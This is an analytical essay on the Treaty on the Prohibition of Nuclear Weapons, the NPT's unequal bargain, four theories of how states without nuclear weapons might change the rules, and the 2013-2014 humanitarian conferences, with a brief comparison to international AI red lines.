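# The nuclear ban treaty as a challenge by states without nuclear weapons, and what it predicts for AI red lines

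## Nuclear weapons and the bargain between states with and without them

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, is a 2017 United Nations agreement that forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The governments that negotiated it had no nuclear weapons of their own, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The negotiators were challenging the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which sorts states into two classes with different duties. They were also challenging how diplomats make decisions about nuclear weapons, because nuclear-armed states can block almost any change to the arrangement.

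### Who has the weapons and who shelters under them

Nine states, called the possessor states, have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles on high alert. The United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent of the total. China has the third most, around 620. All these figures are estimates, and they became harder to check when New START expired in February 2026. It was the last treaty that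 required the United States and Russia to declare their deployed strategic forces.

Every other state is a non-possessor state, but some non-possessors rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a humanitarian organisation that supports the ban treaty, counts 33 of these umbrella states. They are the 29 members of NATO without weapons of their own, then Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have separate arrangements with the United States, and finally Belarus, an ally of Russia. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye go further and host American nuclear bombs on their soil. (The president of Belarus says that dozens of Russian weapons are in his country too, though Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of warheads there.)

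That leaves 155 of the world's 197 states, including all those in Africa and Latin America, whose defence involves no nuclear weapons. The umbrella states are in an awkward position because they have legally renounced nuclear weapons, but their defence plans depend on another state's readiness to use them. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports growing criticism of this from other states without nuclear weapons.

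### The NPT bargain

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Article IX, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and no state can qualify through a later test. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's disarmament clause therefore covers only some of the world's nuclear arsenals, although these include the biggest.

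The parties without weapons promise, in Article II, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III obliges them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. In return they get Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits those with the technology to help the others. They also get Article VI, in which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament, and also to negotiate a treaty on general disarmament under international control.

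Article VI, the disarmament clause, is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because states without nuclear weapons wanted it there. Roscini writes in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI* that the nuclear-weapon states resisted any disarmament element. Declassified American documents in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) trace the clause to the other states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American and Soviet negotiators came to support Mexican proposals on disarmament because they needed the states without nuclear weapons to sign.

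The non-possessors did not get a deadline for disarmament, although they accepted deadlines of their own. Under Article III, a state without weapons that joined after the treaty's first 180 days had to begin negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joined, and to have the agreement in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Article VI sets no such deadline. Its only phrase about time, "at an early date", applies to the arms race and not to disarmament, and the duty is to negotiate, not to disarm. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore keep its arsenal for decades without clearly breaking the treaty on any particular day. The NPT also sets up no body to rule on whether a state has done so. Roscini calls Article VI perhaps the most ambiguous provision in the treaty.

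In an advisory opinion of July 1996, which a paper from the International Panel on Fissile Materials cites, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. That is a stronger duty than the article's wording suggests. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the judges set no deadline either.

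The original NPT offered non-possessors one source of leverage, which they gave up in 1995. Article X limited the treaty to an initial 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let non-possessors ask at each renewal what the nuclear-weapon states had done about Article VI. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, records that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France had made indefinite and unconditional extension a major aim of their foreign policy, while non-aligned states wanted to commit the nuclear-weapon states to a programme of disarmament. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-possessors' renunciation of nuclear weapons now had no end date, even though there was still no deadline for the disarmament they had bargained for.

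The nuclear-weapon states have a reasonable reply to the charge that the NPT favours them. States without nuclear weapons benefit from the treaty even if nobody disarms, because their neighbours have renounced the bomb too, and the preamble gives the danger of more states acquiring nuclear weapons as a reason for the treaty. Arsenals have also shrunk since the height of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States together had 60,000 to 80,000 warheads, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials paper. That is several times the world total today. But Washington and Moscow made most of those cuts through bilateral treaties or unilateral decisions. States without nuclear weapons took no part in the bilateral talks and had no means of restarting them.

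### Deterrence

Possessor states justify keeping nuclear weapons by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would not accept. Its defenders argue that if the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities after a first strike, nothing the attacker might win would justify the loss. The threat only works if the weapons can survive a surprise attack. Kristensen and Korda note that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States defend their missile submarines as stabilising for this reason, because an enemy can hardly destroy them all at once. Extended deterrence applies the threat to attacks on allies, so that an attack on Estonia or Japan risks an American nuclear reply. An adversary may doubt that Washington would really endanger New York for Tallinn, and the allies try to remove that doubt by stationing bombs in Europe, exercising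 together and making public commitments. In July 2025, France and the United Kingdom jointly declared that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. Defenders of deterrence point out that the major powers have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945, after two such wars in the preceding thirty-one years. They add that extended deterrence limits the number of possessors, because an ally with a dependable guarantee has less reason to build its own bomb. They also argue that a state that disarmed while its rival did not would be open to blackmail.

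### How the consensus rule becomes a veto

A state without nuclear weapons that finds this unconvincing can raise it at the NPT review conferences, which normally take place every five years. The treaty sets no procedure for these conferences. The parties adopt rules for each one separately, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2023).

The draft rules for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow a vote when consensus fails, despite the conferences' reputation for strict consensus. Rule 28 asks delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the president must put off any vote for 48 hours and keep trying. After that, the conference may decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, provided that this majority includes at least half of the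 participating states plus one. On paper, the states without nuclear weapons could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states.

The review conferences have never adopted a final document by vote, probably because such a document has little force beyond its political weight. If the five nuclear-weapon states voted against one, it would commit everyone except the states whose weapons it was about. In practice the conferences follow a consensus rule, which lets any participant block a decision and so gives each nuclear-weapon state a veto. Russia used its veto in 2022. *One Year In*, a review of American nuclear policy in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, attributes that conference's failure largely to Russian intransigence over the war in Ukraine.

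Non-possessors can block too. In 2026, a deadlock between the United States and Iran left the conference without a text (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The veto is formally equal, but its effects are unequal because a failed conference leaves the existing situation in place, with five parties having nuclear weapons and the rest having none. A possessor that wants no new disarmament commitments can accept that outcome, while a non-possessor that wants them gains nothing by blocking.

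Changing the treaty itself is even harder, because each nuclear-weapon state in it has a legal veto. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Adding a deadline to Article VI would therefore require the consent of all five states it would bind.

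The other main forum is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of 65 states that negotiates global arms treaties. All nine states with nuclear weapons are members, including the four outside the NPT. Even the annual programme of work requires consensus, so one state can prevent talks from starting. Pakistan has blocked talks this way since 2009 on a proposed treaty against making more nuclear material for weapons. The last treaty the Conference negotiated was the nuclear test ban of 1996, and India blocked consensus on the final text. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. The vote bypassed the consensus rule, but the test ban has still not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and several of them, including some with nuclear weapons,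 have not.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

If India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war, fallout would drift over countries that had no part in it. If enough smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would dim the sun and cut harvests, and people could starve in places far from any explosion. Suppose the chance of such a war is one in a thousand each year (an illustrative number, since nobody knows the real one). Over a century, the chance would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or a little under one in ten. Is that risk tolerable, and who gets to decide?

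The first question concerns a catastrophic threshold, the level of harm, risk or capability past which people hold a technology to be unacceptable. The second concerns standing, a recognised right to take part in deciding a question. The possessor governments answer both questions for themselves. Each decides how many warheads it keeps on alert and what would justify a launch. Umbrella states get some say through their alliances. A government in Kenya or Nepal gets none, though its people might go hungry because of a launch.

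States that agree about the harm nuclear weapons would cause can still disagree about who should have a say over them. In 2010 the NPT parties, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons, but none of the five took this to mean that other states should share in decisions about their arsenals. Someone who believes in deterrence can fully accept the famine scenario and reply that the threat of catastrophe keeps the peace, which benefits bystanders too. The opposing case starts from consent. Norwegian People's Aid argues that the conduct of a minority of states creates "nuclear risks that affect the security of all States". If so, the states that want to keep the weapons are poorly placed to judge alone whether the benefit is worth the risk.

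The historical record does little to settle how safe nuclear deterrence is. Eighty years without nuclear war are what one would expect if deterrence were very safe, but they would not be surprising if it were fairly dangerous. Even if the annual risk of nuclear war were as high as one in a hundred, the world would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. Because the risk is so uncertain, it matters a lot whose judgement of it counts.

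An AI red line is a flat prohibition on some use, behaviour or capability of AI, whatever its benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN in 2025, asks governments to agree on such prohibitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes them as a way to define thresholds of unacceptable risk. AI red lines invite comparison with nuclear weapons because companies in a few developer states, mainly the United States and China, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but the harm could also reach non-developer states, which have no such company and, so far, little say in where the lines should go.

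## Theories of how states without a weapon can change the rules about it

The ban treaty won 122 votes at the UN in July 2017, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Many campaigners had wanted a comprehensive disarmament convention, but that would have needed the states that possess nuclear weapons, and its prospects looked hopeless. *The TPNW enters into force*, a paper from the French military research institute IRSEM, describes how the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred organisations, switched in 2013 to seeking a simple prohibition, which could go ahead quickly and without those states.

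Supporters of the treaty have two theories of how it could influence governments that reject it, one based on stigma and the other on resistance. Some critics expect it to have no influence, and others expect its influence to be harmful. Each of these four views leads to predictions about what should happen after 2017, though some of the most quoted facts about the treaty fit all four.

### Stigma and the life cycle of a norm

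Political scientists use "norm" for a standard of right and wrong conduct that applies to actors of a certain kind, such as states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads in three stages. During emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this on behalf of soldiers wounded in war. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. During a cascade, governments adopt the norm because others have, even if nobody at home is demanding it. After internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, as few now argue about whether women should vote.

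Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel mines spread much faster, from about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, by May 1997 to 124 by that December.

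After the tipping point, states adopt the new rule largely because of stigma. Governments want approval abroad partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries think. They also want to belong to the group they identify with, such as liberal or European states, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. A treaty helps by defining what counts as a violation, so that governments can coordinate their disapproval. Sauer and Reveraert (2019), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, describe the ban treaty's main goal as starting a debate inside the nuclear-armed states and their allies by stigmatising the weapons and those who have them.

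A third of today's 197 states is about 66, and the ban treaty won nearly twice as many votes. But Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a cascade also needs some "critical states", and one test of a critical state is whether the norm can achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain, which did make them, came to support the ban in mid-1997, which may have helped set off the cascade. The nuclear ban treaty has no comparable supporters. It does have the support of South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Finnemore and Sikkink allow that moral stature can also make a state critical. They also stress that many norms never reach a tipping point, and they know of no way to predict when one will. So the theory explains how the ban treaty could succeed but gives little reason to expect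 that it will.

Weak states may already have changed the rules about nuclear weapons once, by helping to create the stigma against using them first. Leading Americans did not expect this stigma in the 1950s. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes how a "nuclear taboo" formed instead. The taboo is a shared belief that first use is wrong, which is distinct from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. Tannenwald argues that a worldwide protest movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons did much to create that belief. The American government long resisted it because it wanted to keep its freedom to rely on the weapons. The stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only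 in the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form.

A rationalist would answer that no movement was needed. No defence exists against nuclear weapons, so rivals would naturally settle on the line between nuclear and conventional arms as the place to stop escalating. Tannenwald replies that people had to draw that line, and then defend it whenever engineers developed a smaller and less destructive bomb.

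Even so, the taboo is a limited precedent. It concerns first use, so a state can respect it while keeping every warhead and threatening retaliation. The ban treaty's supporters want to extend the stigma to possession and deterrence, which would require nuclear-armed states to give up far more.

The campaign is also an imperfect test of the theory. An article in E-International Relations reports that ICAN's leaders knew the academic literature on stigmatising weapons and set out to make pariahs of nuclear weapons and their defenders. A campaign that follows a model will resemble it, so we can learn little from the resemblance about whether the later stages will arrive. Borrie, Spies and Wan, who worked on disarmament at the UN, also see limits in models that explain new norms by networks of advocates, and call for more evidence on how this treaty came about.

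The stigma account predicts that membership will grow and official language will shift first. Umbrella states will then begin to waver, since many have liberal reputations to protect, and the states that have nuclear weapons will follow last. The account would be failing if membership stalled, if umbrella states grew more attached to nuclear weapons, or if leaders could threaten to use them without damaging their reputations. It does not predict how long the change will take, though. Women's suffrage took eight decades to reach its tipping point, and the ban treaty is nine years old.

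Because behaviour changes so late, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify themselves. American officials felt they had to explain why they still needed landmines in South Korea, which showed that they recognised a norm against mines. This test is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because possessor governments were defending their arsenals long before anyone proposed the ban treaty. Only a change in that defence would be evidence of a norm, for instance if a government that used to call its weapons the guarantee of its security began to call them a temporary necessity.

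World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* describes a less demanding measure of success that campaigners also use, which is whether states that keep their arsenals find it politically harder to use them. This effect could be real and very valuable, but it is difficult to observe because a decision not to use a weapon leaves little trace. The article also reports doubts, including Tannenwald's, about whether the taboo on using nuclear weapons is holding at all.

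### Resistance to a hierarchy

By 2017 the United States and Russia had cut their deployed strategic warheads from at least 10,000 to about 3,200. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a Carnegie Endowment paper critical of the treaty, explains that this impresses few other governments because citing the cuts is a bit like a slaveholder saying that he used to have a hundred slaves and now has only thirty-two. If having any nuclear weapons is wrong, cutting their number does not remove the wrong unless it reaches zero.

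In *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, Ritchie and Egeland (2018) read the ban treaty as a revolt against this inequality. They borrow four kinds of power from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Compulsory power is direct control through threats and force, and a nuclear arsenal is the extreme case. Institutional power works through rules, such as the NPT's recognition of only five nuclear-weapon states. Structural power comes from position, such as the permanent, veto-wielding seats those five states hold on the UN Security Council. Productive power is the ability to set the terms in which people discuss a subject, and so to decide what sounds like common sense.

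Egeland's *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021) gives an example of productive power. Officials and scholars often present "nuclear order" as the pragmatic course between unrestrained anarchy and prompt disarmament. Egeland calls this a political ideology that has entrenched the existing distribution of power. Under this framing, a government that asks for disarmament within, say, ten years looks as extreme as one that wants no limits, before anyone has examined its argument. Ritchie's *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* calls such a system "hegemony", following the theorists Antonio Gramsci and Robert Cox. Hegemony rests on consent as well as force, because the weaker parties come to accept an arrangement that disadvantages them as normal.

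Non-possessors could not match the possessors' weapons or their seats on the Security Council, but they could withdraw their consent. From 2010 on, through the humanitarian initiative, they shifted the debate from state security to the harm that nuclear weapons do to people, a subject on which any government can claim to speak. They then used the UN, where they had the votes, to turn this argument into law. Ritchie and Egeland write that the possessors' almost certain refusal to sign was "precisely the point", because the treaty would record its members' rejection of the existing arrangement and leave no special category for the five to claim. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* (Müller and Wunderlich 2020) calls the treaty "a daring act of self-empowerment".

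On this reading, states without nuclear weapons would first gain standing, meaning a recognised part in decisions about nuclear risk, and any disarmament would come later. Ritchie and Egeland quote a Jamaican diplomat, Shorna-Kay Richards, who said in 2016 that the initiative had proved that states without nuclear weapons have a say. Her remark is good evidence of how the initiative's members felt, but weaker evidence of their standing, which also depends on recognition from the governments that used to ignore them. Ritchie and Egeland also observe that people often experience resistance as worthwhile for its own sake. If resisting already counts as success, no later event can show that the resistance failed.

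A fair test would therefore look at whether possessor and umbrella governments attend meetings that non-possessors organise, answer their questions about the risks, or accept procedures that give non-possessors a role. The resistance account fails if possessors go on deciding alone and feel no need to reply, or if non-possessors go back to treating nuclear policy as a matter for the powerful. Growing disagreement between the two camps would not count as failure. In another article, Ritchie argues that attempts at "bridge building" between them can close down a debate that ought to stay open.

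The revolt had its own hierarchy. The Norwegian government, which is under NATO's nuclear umbrella, paid for much of the early research and helped ICAN set up an office in Geneva, and the network usually excluded civil society groups that doubted the case for a ban. The states behind the ban treaty also did not reject the NPT, although it established the nuclear hierarchy they were resisting. Ritchie explains that they value the rule against the spread of nuclear weapons and justify their own treaty as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI of the NPT calls for.

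Ritchie and Egeland expected division within the NPT to continue in the short to medium term. They expected nuclear-armed states to change their policies only once moral pressure, combined with other pressures and incentives, becomes irresistible. Their account gives no way to tell in advance how much pressure would be enough.

### Security first

France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the ban ignored security considerations and would not eliminate nuclear weapons. Their objection fits the realist theory of international relations, which holds that states look after their own survival because no higher authority protects them, and that their behavior depends mostly on the distribution of military power. Tannenwald notes that a realist would see the nuclear taboo as little more than prudence, and would expect any tradition of non-use to serve the interests of the strongest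 states.

Perkovich sees some reason in this view and argues that the order of steps matters. Prohibiting nuclear attacks first would make sense if they were likely to be unprovoked, but few experts expect that. They worry more that a country will use nuclear weapons against a conventional or biological attack it cannot stop any other way. In that case, countries first need another way to stop such attacks, and a ban before then is premature. Suppose that Indian tanks entered Pakistan after a terrorist attack and were defeating its army. Pakistan's military leaders have said that they would use nuclear weapons to stop such an advance. They might not, but a treaty that neither country had signed would probably have little influence on the decision.

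The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also fits this account. According to Perkovich, nuclear-armed states accepted that ban without any verification partly because they thought they could do without biological weapons, since they could still answer a biological attack with nuclear ones.

Joining the ban treaty requires little of most of its supporters, because they have no nuclear weapons, no plans to build them and no nuclear-armed protector. They may offend a powerful state by signing, but they have almost nothing to change, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for the norm. Umbrella states would have to give up an ally's protection, so their choices are much more informative than the number of members.

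The sceptical account also has a weakness, which Perkovich stresses. If governments will disarm when their security allows it, they should be able to describe the conditions, including how inspectors would check that nobody had hidden a few bombs and who would act against a cheat that has a veto on the Security Council. In 2017 no nuclear-armed state had publicly worked out what a verifiable and enforceable disarmament system would look like, although states routinely design weapons that they may never build. Perkovich considers this reluctance evidence of bad faith.

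Sceptics predict that the treaty will change neither arsenals nor alliances. They would be wrong if a nuclear-armed state made deep cuts, or an ally gave up nuclear protection, under pressure from the new norm and without any improvement in its security. Observers would have to judge the threat separately, from such things as troop deployments and relations with rivals, because otherwise a sceptic could explain away any cut by saying that the state must have felt safer. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the sceptics' prediction more likely to hold. *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, finds that the war has polarised supporters of disarmament and deterrence, and that disarmament will have little appeal in the near term for states that rely on nuclear weapons.

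### Pressure in the wrong places

Governments that oppose the treaty sometimes call it both useless and dangerous. The two charges are hard to combine, because a treaty that changes nothing cannot weaken an alliance. Under the harm account, then, stigma does work, but mainly on the wrong states.

Perkovich's version starts from the difference between open and closed societies. Campaigners can lobby officials and argue in the press in Britain, the United States and most allied countries, but China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and to some extent France have shut themselves off from the debate. If democracies feel more bound by the norm than their adversaries do, a crisis could favour the side that cares less about norms. Perkovich concludes that the treaty would do no harm in most of the crises he considers. This imbalance is the one possible exception, and its effect is difficult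 to assess.

On this account, alliances are also at risk. Western governments feared that the treaty would stir up dissent within and between their countries, which could embolden China, North Korea and Russia. Japan warned that talks without the nuclear-weapon states would deepen divisions among the non-nuclear states too.

Perkovich also warns that the campaign might start the public debate it wants and then lose it. More than 60 per cent of countries favoured a prohibition treaty, but those that did not support the effort were home to more than 60 per cent of the world's people. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons had rarely needed to defend them to their voters. If they now had to, and won the argument, they would have public endorsement of their arsenals and face less pressure to disarm.

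Finally, opponents fear that the ban treaty draws effort away from the NPT. But Perkovich also reports that states without nuclear weapons were already reluctant to strengthen the rules against proliferation while nuclear-armed states made so little progress on disarmament. Frustration over disarmament could therefore have produced both the ban treaty and the NPT's problems, without one causing the other.

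The harm account predicts that pressure will appear almost only in democracies, that allies will quarrel over the treaty, and that the NPT will lose support or authority because of it. It fails if alliances stay as united as before and the NPT's members meet their obligations. It also fails if stigma restrains closed governments as much as open ones, because then neither side would gain an advantage.

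### Evidence that fits every account

The fact that no possessor has joined is one of the least useful for choosing among the four accounts, because all of them expect possessors to stay out for many years. Critics cite it more often than any other fact, and ICAN acknowledges it while still calling the treaty indispensable for strengthening the taboo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the stigma and sceptical accounts equally likely. They put the chance of no possessor joining within ten years at 95 per cent if the stigma account is right and 99 per cent if the sceptical one is. If none joins in that time, their confidence in the stigma account falls only from 50 per cent to 49. An umbrella state joining would be much stronger evidence. Suppose they put the chance of at least one doing so in the same period at 20 per cent on the stigma account and 2 per cent on the sceptical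 one. Their confidence in the stigma account would then rise from 50 per cent to 91 if one joined, and fall to 45 if none did.

The hostility of nuclear-armed states is also ambiguous. Ritchie and Egeland point out that American officials publicly dismissed the ban while privately urging NATO allies to vote against negotiations, arguing that a ban could delegitimise deterrence. This counts against the view that the treaty is an empty gesture, or at least shows that the officials were not sure it was. But they would have behaved the same way if they had expected the treaty to damage their alliances.

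Similar caution applies to changes in what leaders say. At their 2022 summit in Bali, the leaders of the G20, which includes nuclear-armed states, condemned nuclear threats. The Toda Peace Institute, in *After five years what impact has the nuclear ban treaty had*, sees the influence of the treaty's supporters in that condemnation. That may be right, but Russia's threats over Ukraine gave those leaders a reason to object even without the treaty. The long record of nuclear weapons not being used cannot settle how safe deterrence is, and it cannot by itself show that a taboo has prevented their use.

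The theories disagree more clearly about umbrella states, the difference between open and closed societies, and whether states that have the weapon become accountable to anyone else.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Membership grows, official language shifts, umbrella states waver and possessors follow late | Membership over time, the wording of official statements, umbrella states' policies, surveys, investors' decisions |
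| Resistance | Non-possessors gain standing before arsenals change | Conference records, votes, possessors' attendance and replies, changes in procedure |
| Sceptical | The treaty moves neither arsenals nor alliances | Arsenals and alliance policies, set against changes in military threats |
| Harm | Pressure falls on democracies, allies split and the NPT weakens | Comparisons of open and closed societies, disputes between allies, the conduct of NPT members |

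## The humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014: what was shown and claimed

The humanitarian initiative took its main factual claim from the Red Cross. In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, Kellenberger (2010), then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told diplomats in Geneva that the ICRC had just studied whether it or any other agency could bring aid to the victims of a nuclear attack. It found that some countries had a little capacity, but that there was hardly any internationally and no realistic plan for coordinating it. He claimed a voice for the ICRC in the nuclear debate partly because one of its doctors, Marcel Junod, had treated survivors in Hiroshima, and partly because another such attack could make its work impossible. States without nuclear weapons would soon claim a voice on similar grounds, because they too would have to live with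 the consequences.

A month later the NPT review conference agreed on its sentence about "catastrophic humanitarian consequences". It also reaffirmed that all states must comply at all times with international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. According to *The story so far*, a briefing on the initiative, no earlier final document had referred to those consequences. The parties did not go as far as Kellenberger, who found it difficult to imagine any lawful use of nuclear weapons. But the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted the sentence, and other governments quoted it back to them for the next five years.

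### Oslo without the five

Norway held the first conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. It consisted of expert talks on the effects of nuclear explosions and included no negotiations. UN agencies and the ICRC spoke about relief. *Conference report* (Fihn and Acheson, 2013), written for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes speakers drawing on simulations, records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and evidence from the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

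Attendance counts vary slightly. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) gives 127 states, and *Historic movement begins towards ban on nuclear weapons* (2013), by Article 36, a British group in the ICAN coalition, lists all 127 by name. *The CD addresses Oslo* (Acheson and Dalbert, 2013) gives a figure of 132, which dates from the last day of the meeting, without a list of states to support it.

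Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, drew three conclusions as chair. It was unlikely that any state or international body could deal adequately with the emergency after a nuclear explosion, and it might not be possible to create that capacity. Past use and testing had shown devastating immediate and long-term effects. The effects of an explosion would also cross national borders. *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* (Schmitt, 2013) attributed the first conclusion to 127 countries, but the conclusions were the chair's own, so they are better evidence of what Norway took from the meeting than of what the other 126 governments thought.

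Many of the participants were umbrella states. European Leadership Network's *Oslo Rumors and Realities* (2013) records that Japan came, as did every NATO member except Bulgaria and the alliance's three nuclear powers. India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states that attended. According to Schmitt, India joined the governments that called elimination the only way to prevent nuclear use. Neither India nor Pakistan belongs to the NPT, so nobody could accuse them of neglecting its disarmament clause. This probably made the meeting more comfortable for them than it would have been for the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

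The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom had jointly announced that they would not attend. *After Oslo* (Borrie and Caughley 2013), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reproduces their statement. The five wrote that they understood the serious consequences of nuclear weapons and that nobody could win a nuclear war. They objected that the conference would "divert discussion away from practical steps", and said their own step-by-step approach had proved the most effective way to reduce nuclear dangers. On 5 March they gave further reasons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Britain wanted all efforts to go into getting that body working again. Russia's ambassador feared that outside talks might "pull apart" the body's agenda, and China's ambassador added that new forums would use up a limited budget.

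The five states appear to have decided jointly, rather than separately, not to attend. BASIC (2013), a British security think tank, reports that some of the five had earlier indicated they would attend, and that French sensitivities led the group to act together. Emails the British Foreign Office released under freedom of information law show that its decision depended on what the other four did. The news agency Pressenza reports that Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms control official, told campaigners the five had consulted and "all agreed not to attend".

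Borrie and Caughley found the stated reasons weak. The Conference on Disarmament had done no substantive work since 1996, so there was little work for Oslo to distract it from. The NPT parties had agreed lists of disarmament steps in 2000 and 2010, but those lists did not require states to take the steps in order or forbid them to discuss anything else meanwhile. The five had also gone outside the established forums themselves when it suited them, for instance to hold summits on nuclear security.

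Another worry was better founded. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. will attend Vienna Conference* (2014) attributes the boycott to a fear that the conferences would become a platform for pressing for the elimination of nuclear weapons. ICAN had spent the weekend before the Oslo meeting campaigning for a ban at a forum with more than 400 participants. Norway kept the two events separate, but Fihn and Acheson name fifteen governments that called for a ban at the conference itself. The five guessed correctly where the initiative was going, but by staying away they gave up their best chance to influence it. Borrie and Caughley think irritation at the boycott almost certainly won the initiative more supporters.

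### Nayarit and Vienna

Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014. Delegations from 146 states attended, according to the chair's summary of the *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke, as did experts on single explosions and on large-scale attacks (Arms Control Association, 2014). The discussion moved from what an explosion would do to how likely one was. The chair concluded that the risk was growing because of proliferation, cyber-attacks on command networks, human error and the possibility of terrorists getting a weapon.

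The chair then went well beyond the facts that the experts had presented. The chair said that states had eliminated weapons in the past after outlawing them, that the time had come for a diplomatic process, with a timetable, leading to a legally binding instrument, and that Nayarit was "a point of no return". The chair also believed that awareness of the humanitarian impact was already changing hearts and minds worldwide, but nobody had surveyed the delegates before and after the conference, and many had presumably come because they already agreed.

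Austria held the third conference in Vienna on 8 and 9 December 2014, with 158 states attending. Survivors of nuclear testing gave evidence alongside survivors of the 1945 bombings, and the programme now included international law. *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a summary that Austria presented under its "sole responsibility", found that no comprehensive legal rule banned the possession, transfer, production and use of nuclear weapons. It also distinguishes between the delegations' views more carefully than the summaries of the first two conferences. A majority wanted an agreed legal framework for eliminating nuclear weapons, and many supported a new instrument to prohibit them. "A number of delegations" still preferred a step-by-step approach and wanted the security environment to be taken into account.

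The United States and the United Kingdom attended for the first time at Vienna. In the UK government's *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014), the British ambassador agreed that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences, but argued that a ban would endanger the stability that the weapons help provide. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014) describes sarcastic laughter when a campaigner, Richard Lennane, professed "admiration" for the American delegate's speech, which he said was so badly timed that it had used up the goodwill the United States had earned by coming.

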